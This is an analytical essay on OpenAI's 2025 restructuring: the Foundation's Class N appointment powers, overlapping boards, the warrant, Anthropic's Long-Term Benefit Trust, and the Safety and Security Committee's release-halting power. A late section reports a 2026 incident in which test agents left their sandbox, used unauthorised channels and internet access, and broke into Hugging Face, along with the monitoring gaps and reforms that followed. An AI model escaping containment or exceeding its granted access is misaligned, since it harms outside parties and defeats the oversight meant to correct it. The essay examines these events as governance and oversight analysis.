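# Does the OpenAI Foundation really control OpenAI Group PBC?

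## The October 2025 structure and the rights it gives the Foundation

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two main legal bodies. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit. OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), which develops and sells the models, is a for-profit corporation with outside shareholders. Their shared stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says that the Foundation controls the company. If that holds in practice, a charity can overrule one of the world's most valuable businesses when the mission and the profits conflict. Critics have doubted that the Foundation has this control since the two bodies took their present form on 28 October 2025.

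### From 2019 to the closing

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit and expected donations to pay for the research. Donations could not keep up with the cost of computing power, and in 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge. OpenAI also warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, according to its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

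In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that arrangement. A new for-profit corporation would run the whole business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted the change so it could raise money. Many potential investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, and those who did invest had made changing it a condition, according to *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI policy advocates. The campaign opposed the plan, arguing that nonprofit control was so central to the mission that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public.

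The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the restructuring because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said that the nonprofit would keep control. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The deal closed in October 2025, after both had agreed not to object. Their conditions are in the restructuring agreements, a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

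### Owning the company and controlling it

OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's stated public benefit is its mission. In ordinary business decisions, the directors weigh the mission alongside the other two interests, but on safety and security issues they may consider only the mission.

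At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI describes the extra shares as "significant" but gives no number.

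The stake has since gained value. At the end of 2025 the Foundation had $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to its tax filing, which The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion. The 26% figure dates from the day of the closing and will fall whenever the company sells shares to new investors.

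The Foundation's say over the board comes from a special class of stock called Class N, which only the Foundation holds, and not from the size of its stake. Fortune (2026) equated shares with control when it reported that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring. There may be just one Class N share. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post from a firm that registers Delaware companies, gives the number of authorised common shares as 17,870,000,001, and the single share above the round number is probably the Class N share.

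Aguilar and Bracy (2026) argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. Their claim holds for choosing directors, but less well for keeping them in office, where ordinary shares matter.

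### What Class N stock allows

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the terms. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as sole. Some early accounts omitted this distinction. For example, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation as having the sole power to appoint and remove directors.

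The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can do any of the following:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amend the article of its certificate of incorporation (its founding document) that contains the mission;
3. agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in venture financing usually means a merger or a sale of the company, or sell material assets;
4. issue more Class N stock;
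5. create or issue other shares with a vote on the election of directors, or give such a vote to existing shares;
6. change its certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

Much of this list protects the appointment power. If the company could issue Class N stock to someone else, or give ordinary shares a vote in board elections, the Foundation's right would soon be worth little. As an exception to the ban on new voting shares, the company may issue Class B common stock in an acquisition, and may authorise more of it, without the Foundation's consent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a mostly hostile commentary, reads the clause to mean that Class B shares cannot vote. But the exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no vote affecting directors, so they probably have one. Perhaps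 it is a vote on removing directors, or one that would return if the Class N stock disappeared.

As Class N holder, the Foundation has no vote on most company decisions, including budgets, prices, lobbying, ordinary contracts and the choice of chief executive. It acts on safety and security separately, through a committee of its board.

The power to dismiss the chief executive is the most telling case. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman directly, though he soon returned. Under the October 2025 bylaws, dismissal requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The article, from a trade newsletter, summarises evidence that the Columbia law professor David Schizer gave for Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, in Musk's lawsuit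 against Altman. With eight non-employee directors, six would have to agree, so three could block the dismissal. The Foundation could replace those three, but it would then take two decisions instead of one, and the people outvoted in the first would have warning of the second. Mowshowitz is otherwise fairly content with the control terms, but would have liked the Foundation to have the power to hire and fire the chief executive itself, and thinks the extra layer between the boards could matter a great deal when events move fast.

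The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's own board. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in the Class N rights. The notice allows time for a challenge but does not give the attorney general a veto. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, the Foundation still held its Class N rights and nobody had amended the certificate. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which would be a harder test of those rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will survive the listing.

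### How shareholders can remove a director

The missing "sole" is consistent with the certificate. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) found that the certificate also lets the shareholders dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders cannot use this power to remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

If the Foundation voted its 26% against removing a director, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote in favour for the removal to pass. This assumes that every share has one vote and that the two-thirds requirement means two-thirds of all shares, so the other shareholders, who have 74% between them, would need 66.7%. On the holdings at closing, they could not reach that without Microsoft, because everyone else together has only 47%. Even with Microsoft's support, holders of about 84% of those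 remaining shares would have to vote for removal.

This protection weakens as the Foundation's stake falls. If the Foundation holds a fraction *s* of the votes, the fraction of the other votes needed to dismiss its appointees is (2/3) ÷ (1 − *s*). That is 83% at a 20% stake and 74% at 10%. If the Foundation sells all its shares, two-thirds of the shareholders' votes suffice and it has no say. The Foundation can sell its equity and keep the right to appoint, as Aguilar and Bracy argue, but its appointees would then be easier to dismiss.

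Both assumptions could be wrong. The certificate authorises several classes of stock, including about 5.5 billion preferred shares in various series, and a corporation can give its classes different voting rights. If some outside investors' shares have no vote on removal, the Foundation's share of the votes could be larger than its 26% of the equity. Other voting terms could make it smaller. The two-thirds may also refer only to votes cast, in which case the Foundation could block a removal alone whenever fewer than 78% of the shares took part. The 90% figure therefore illustrates how the rule works and is not a term of the deal.

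The shareholders' power to remove directors is also weaker than it looks, because the Foundation alone chooses the replacements. On a board of nine, shareholders could dismiss three directors in a year. They would have to organise a campaign to do so, while the Foundation can remove a director by a vote of its own board. Not For Private Gain raises a concern about the effect on a director who takes the mission more seriously than investors would like, and who knows that investors can end the appointment. With today's holdings this danger is small, and I guess it is smaller than the danger that no such director gets appointed.

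### Set against the old structure and the abandoned plan

Not For Private Gain compared the October 2025 structure with the previous one and with OpenAI's first proposal. The comparison below covers the points most relevant to control.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of management | Yes, directly | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; approval rights on safety and security |
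| Mission ahead of profit | Yes, in all decisions | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |

The change in the middle row narrows the mission's legal priority. Under the old structure, that priority was written into the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial subsidiary, as Not For Private Gain stressed in a May 2025 letter, and it applied to everything the business did. Now it applies to one field, and OpenAI has not published where that field ends. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision where commercial interests and the mission could diverge and the directors may still weigh one against the other.

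OpenAI had earlier promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to commercialise it. Both the promise and the limit on Microsoft's rights are gone. The Foundation can now influence what happens to AGI only as it can for any other product, by choosing directors and using its approval rights on safety. Not For Private Gain concedes that the old promise would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

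OpenAI argues that the nonprofit kept control. "The nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit," wrote Taylor (2025), the chair of both boards, in *Built to benefit everyone*. OpenAI had already listed the grounds in its letter to Bonta: sole power to appoint directors, power to remove them at any time for any reason, and consent rights over the largest decisions. This is a serious argument in corporate law, because directors run a corporation and whoever can replace all of them at will can normally get its way. The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings set out to protect the nonprofit's control, the primacy of the safety mission, and fair treatment of the nonprofit. But the department overstates the result when it announces that the mission will have primacy "throughout the OpenAI enterprise", since the agreements secure that primacy only on safety and security, and directors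 still balance the mission against other interests in other decisions.

Not For Private Gain concludes that the outcome is a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the control the nonprofit had before. Mowshowitz largely agrees about the control terms, even though he regards the nonprofit's loss of its claim to profits above the cap as theft. Both are among the deal's sharper critics, so their view that the control terms are better than the plan's is some evidence that the terms have substance.

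The same terms would also suit managers who wanted to avoid outside interference. The Foundation's sole power to appoint the board is an obstacle to any hostile bidder, and Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at closing. If most of them are loyal first to the company, Class N stock protects them from Microsoft and other large shareholders but does little for the mission.

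The text of the agreements cannot rule that out. It depends on whether the people who hold the Foundation's powers are independent of the company they are supposed to control, whether they can stop an unsafe decision in time and do so, and whether anyone can compel them to act if they don't.

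## The people who hold the appointment power, compared with Anthropic's trust

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members make up the company's entire board. So most of the people who judge the company's directors on the Foundation's behalf are those directors themselves.

The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that Christiano was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation's announcement says that at the company he is a non-voting observer, like Kolter.

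The table combines that announcement with a roster that Not For Private Gain (2026) compiled shortly before Christiano joined. The campaign got some of its information on business ties from *The OpenAI Files*, a dossier by two watchdog groups.

| Foundation director | Vote on the company's board | Listed business tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
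| Sam Altman, the company's chief executive | Yes | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
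| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | No | None |
| Paul Christiano | No | Joined after the list appeared |

### What it would take to remove a director

The number of votes needed depends on the Foundation's bylaws. Delaware's default rule is a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. If the Foundation follows that rule and everyone attends, removing a director takes six of eleven votes. Kolter and Christiano would then need the support of four dual directors, who would have to vote to remove themselves if the aim were to replace the company's entire board.

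Four directors on the list have no business ties, and Christiano says he holds no OpenAI equity. If those five voted together, they would still be one vote short of removing anyone, so the six directors with ties can block any removal.

At the closing in October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors. Kolter was the only one without a seat on the company's board, and he needed the votes of four of the other seven for a majority. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, after which he needed five of the other nine. Christiano then joined the Foundation's board without taking a company seat, so he and Kolter together need four of those nine.

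These three appointments are also the best evidence so far of how the Foundation picks people. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects the July pair with the possible stock market listing. The bankers can vote on both boards, while the safety researcher can vote only on the Foundation's. There is a good reason for this difference, since the restructuring agreements called for another director without a company seat, but it leaves the company's board with no voting AI safety researcher.

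Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, sounds independent of the company. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. But one reader replied that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with low integrity. Another asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement on leaving. He confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement and gave his reason for not saying so publicly, which one of his questioners found reasonable.

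### Two duties in one person

As Foundation directors, the nine owe a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of care and loyalty) to the Foundation, its mission and the public. As company directors, they must also consider shareholders' returns, except on safety and security. The two duties usually require the same decision.

Suppose, though, that the company's board approves a lobbying campaign against a safety law because the law would reduce revenue. The company's directors may consider that. The Foundation's board should then ask whether the campaign serves the mission and, if it doesn't, whether to replace the directors who approved it. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would have approved the campaign themselves as company directors. They would have to condemn a decision they had made under different rules, for reasons they probably still thought were good.

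Not For Private Gain doubted in 2025 that even well-informed directors acting in complete good faith could do this consistently. The campaign argued that if they end up loyal to the company first, the power to hire and fire becomes "effectively meaningless" as a form of nonprofit control.

An ordinary board answers to shareholders, who can vote it out. OpenAI's company board answers to the Foundation's board, which has mostly the same members and fills its own vacancies. So if the directors stopped caring about the mission, Class N stock would mainly protect them from investors, as the campaign warned, and the two outsiders on the Foundation's board could do little about it.

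At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, Taylor answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research staff, so his answer is only weak evidence of how he thinks about the Foundation, but it is still an odd description of a body that is supposed to control the company.

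OpenAI says it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because directors who take part in the company's decisions know what it is doing, while a separate board of part-time outsiders could depend on what management chose to tell it. Separate boards could also contradict each other in an emergency. Many corporate groups appoint the parent's directors to their subsidiaries' boards for these reasons.

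But in most such groups the parent owns all or nearly all of the subsidiary, so it has little reason to disagree with the other owners. Outside shareholders held 74% of OpenAI Group at closing. The observer seats also weaken the argument about information, because if Kolter and Christiano can follow the company's business without a vote on its board, other Foundation directors could too.

### How much the safeguards help

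The restructuring agreements contain several protections against divided loyalty. One requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors when to overrule the company. Not For Private Gain presumes that the training takes place, although OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it, and asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

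A majority of the company's directors must also be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides whether a relationship does. Before the July appointments, OpenAI's roster listed every director except Altman as independent. If Vélez and Vince also count as independent, eight of the nine directors qualify. Only three would qualify if the business ties in the table were disqualifying.

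Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point but concedes that the board passes if independence only means not working for the company. Some of the ties also matter more than others. Sierra and Poe offer products that run on OpenAI's models, so a delayed release could hurt Taylor's and D'Angelo's businesses directly. BNY is a very large bank, and OpenAI is presumably one of its many suppliers. The campaign gives no example of a tie that changed a director's vote.

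A stricter test would help with these conflicts but not with dual loyalty. Even if Nakasone and Seligman had no dealings with OpenAI, they would still have to consider shareholders' returns whenever they acted as company directors.

The agreements also call for the company's board to have three committees with only independent members, which excludes Altman. The committees would cover audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that they exist.

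The most useful safeguard is the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to meet it, and Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline. He may not be what OpenAI originally promised, though. OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board, which seems to mean that someone on both boards would give up their company seat. No one has done so. But according to the campaign's summary, the agreements require only one more director without a company seat, and in 2025 the campaign had recommended appointing somebody new with relevant expertise.

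Christiano's knowledge probably helps the Foundation more than a reshuffle would have, but doing both would have been better. If one of the nine dual directors also left the company's board, three directors would have no company seat, and they would need the votes of only three of the other eight to remove someone.

### The warrant

The Foundation also has its own financial interest, separate from its directors' interests. Its shares gain value as the company grows, and its warrant gives it more shares if the share price rises tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price rises beyond that threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because it links the Foundation's resources to the long-term value the company creates.

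Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution would serve the public better, and that it could bias the SSC's decisions on releasing models. The long period weakens this argument, because holding a model back for three months has little effect on reaching a target in 2040 unless a competitor takes the market in the meantime.

The bigger problem is probably that the warrant rewards risk-taking. It is worthless if the share price grows steadily to eight times its starting level, but extremely valuable if a gamble takes the price to thirty times that level. If the gamble fails, the warrant is worth nothing, the same as after steady growth. The Foundation's ordinary shares, which are most of its wealth, give it a reason to be cautious because they lose value when a gamble fails. In the tax filing for 2025, the rights to further shares, presumably the warrant,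 made up about a sixth of the total.

None of this money goes to the directors personally. It would pay for grants, and a director can believe that more money for curing diseases also serves humanity, which may make it easier to follow the incentive with a clear conscience. The agreements rule out this reasoning only on safety and security issues, where directors are not allowed to consider even the Foundation's interest as a stockholder.

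### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic, the developer of Claude and a close rival of OpenAI, is also a public benefit corporation, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), partly controls its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let them elect only a few directors and more over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

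The trust can now elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and it kept that right when the company went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, describes how the trust works. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

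According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the four trustees at the time of the October filing were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is a director of Anthropic.

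Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders control enough votes to decide the result. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote. The share lapses after the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, hold stock with no general vote. Anthropic calls this stock Class N, but it is unrelated to the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock.

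Anthropic's trust has the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but its majority is less secure than that suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's certificate, noted that one of the four seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

It is also hard to tell who can end the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. loops found no such power in the certificate and supposed that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can overrule it if they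 agree with each other.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | All nine | Four of seven |
| Members who are also company directors | Nine of eleven | None |
| Who chooses its members | Its own board | The trustees |
| Financial interest in the company | Shares and a warrant | None, by design |
| Other powers | Consent to certain changes; can halt a model's release | No vote on general shareholder matters |
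| Who can get around it | Shareholders can dismiss some directors by a two-thirds vote | Reportedly founders with employees; earlier, a supermajority of investors |

The Foundation has more power than the LTBT and, at the moment, more AI safety expertise. Mowshowitz describes the LTBT as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support this. None of the four is an AI safety researcher, while the Foundation has Kolter and Christiano.

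The LTBT is more independent than the Foundation's board. Its trustees can dismiss a director without removing themselves or a colleague from another board, and they have no shares that would lose value. OpenAI could gain much of this independence without new legal terms. The agreements require at least two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, and the Foundation's board is free to appoint more or to give the company a board of entirely different people, though so far it has chosen not to.

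### The investors' complaint

In a 2026 paper that Fortune covered, Fried and Reiter criticise both companies, worrying that mission guardians who choose themselves can override the people who put up the money. Safety advocates have the opposite concern, that the guardians are too weak or too close to the business.

Their comparison is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board fills its own seats, and it later sued Unilever. The case shows what can go wrong for owners. Shareholders can normally replace directors who do badly, but they can't replace guardians who appoint their own successors, even if those guardians misjudge the mission or drift towards causes of their own. Investors who foresee this may pay less for the shares.

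The paper favors Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors can end it. That preference may already be out of date, because ordinary shareholders have had only 49.9% of the general vote between them since the listing. Anthropic warned them in its filing that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote, as Lichtenberg reported. Letting investors end the arrangement also puts the mission at risk, since they are most likely to do so when the mission is costing them a lot of money, which is when the guardians are supposed to matter most.

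The two complaints can be reconciled, because both arise from the Foundation and the trust choosing their own members. At OpenAI, the danger that Fried and Reiter describe is remote for now, because a Foundation board that shares nine members with the company's board is unlikely to fight the company as Ben & Jerry's board fought Unilever. The danger would grow if the Foundation separated the boards, as the advocates want. But a Foundation that never fights the company cannot put the mission before profit when the two conflict.

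Investors may challenge OpenAI's structure when the company goes public. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if the structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

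## The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a model, and its record

The Foundation can use its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to block a model's release without replacing anyone on the company's board. Not For Private Gain said the most important change from the December 2024 plan was the Foundation's approval rights over safety and security.

The power to appoint directors is broader than the SSC's power to halt a release, but slower. If the company were about to release a dangerous model, the Foundation would have to dismiss directors, find new ones and wait for them to overrule management, whereas the SSC can refuse the release directly. A refusal is also less likely to provoke a revolt. Employees and investors rebelled when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, but they probably wouldn't rebel over a delay of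 a few weeks to one model. The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety issues, so lost revenue is not a valid reason for them to resist.

### How a release decision is made

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to judge whether a model is safe to release. The policy covers severe risks in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research) and has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under the policy, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

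The decision has three steps:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, assesses the model and recommends safeguards.
2. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. According to Stokel-Walker, the final decision belongs to the chief executive or a designated alternate.
3. The SSC oversees that decision and can require more safeguards or halt the release.

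The California Attorney General's memorandum lets the SSC halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. This matters because the company wrote the thresholds. The SSC can also act on harms outside the three areas. Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press that its remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones (Fortune, 2025). That would presumably include a chatbot that damages its users' mental health.

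The committee had four members when OpenAI gave it its current role in September 2024: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If the membership is the same and the committee decides by majority, Kolter needs the votes of two of the other three, all of whom also sit on the company's board. The news site The Decoder reported at the time that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board", which leaves unclear whether it could act alone, but the memorandum gives the authority to the committee itself.

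### What OpenAI has not published

The committee's authority comes from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it, about overseeing safety "processes and practices" in model development and deployment. The full document would probably show whether the Foundation's board, with its nine dual directors, can overrule the committee. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice when the committee's members or chair are replaced. It only bars the chair from sitting on the company's board.

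Because the company is now a separate corporation, the agreements also required a contract between it and the Foundation. The contract must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. That could mean every release needs the committee's approval in advance, or only that the company must stop when the committee objects. The difference matters if the committee is slow or poorly informed, because its silence would block a release under the first reading and allow it under the second. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but did not have to publish it.

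OpenAI also has not said publicly what counts as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon in early 2026. Directors might disagree about whether that contract is a safety issue or an ordinary sale. Kolter's broad reading of the term helps while he is chair, but his successor does not have to follow it.

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the consent, the contract and any definition of the scope were still unpublished, and asked OpenAI to disclose them. In November, Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires so little disclosure. She still thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did.

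### The two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed models many other times, and that it had met no pushback. Based on his testimony, Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with this part of the agreements.

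I think the informal delays are at least as informative as the formal ones. If a request for more data delayed a model, the company apparently waited for the SSC to finish its review, which suggests that the SSC's approval is a real step in the process.

But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the SSC delayed, why, or for how long. The two requests may predate the restructuring, since the committee had been reviewing models for about a year by then. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm. A long delay while a competitor was launching a rival model would be a better test, but the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes does not describe one.

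### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). "Agents" are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own.

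| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents with internet access they should not have |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test; the on-call responders advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal system, and take it offline |
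| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was conducting a review overseen by the SSC and regularly briefing the committee on new security controls. It did not say when it first told the committee about the problem. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC knew about any of the earlier warnings.

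The committee may well not have known about the message board. According to OpenAI, even the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of it. Kolter has a right to the information the company regularly shares with its own board, and to any other AI safety and security information the board receives, but this is of little use when the company's leaders have not understood the problem themselves.

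*Not For Private Gain* argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for how it handled the incident. But a handful of part-time directors can't reasonably be expected to approve every test, because on-call staff have to make such decisions within hours. It is fairer to judge the committee by whether it had examined the rules those staff were following.

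One of those rules was clearly inadequate. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and in internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The SSC's job includes overseeing safety practices during development, so this gap was part of what it was supposed to oversee. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee did not know about the gap or knew and did not get it closed.

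The power to halt a release would have been useless here, because OpenAI was never going to release the research model. The SSC could have intervened only through its wider approval right over safety and security, whose terms are in the unpublished contract.

At the end of its technical report, OpenAI states that the investigation and remedies went through its "established safety governance processes", and describes the SSC's role as independent board-level oversight. That passage mentions nothing the committee asked for or changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report also leaves out the employees' reasoning, which would help explain why the responders let the June test continue.

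The reforms do address that decision. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest training run for longer. It now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which tools are available to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can restart it. Its outline of those rules lists safety, security and other specialist teams, but doesn't require staff to inform the SSC at any point. Sending the most severe alerts to Kolter as well would take almost no extra effort.

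OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, places the decision after the attack, while the *OpenAI Report Card*, which EyesOnOpenAI published in October 2026, places it just before. The change could affect the SSC because it depends on the company's staff for risk assessments, but the other groups may do the work just as well.

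### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made its next major release decision within weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's new model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

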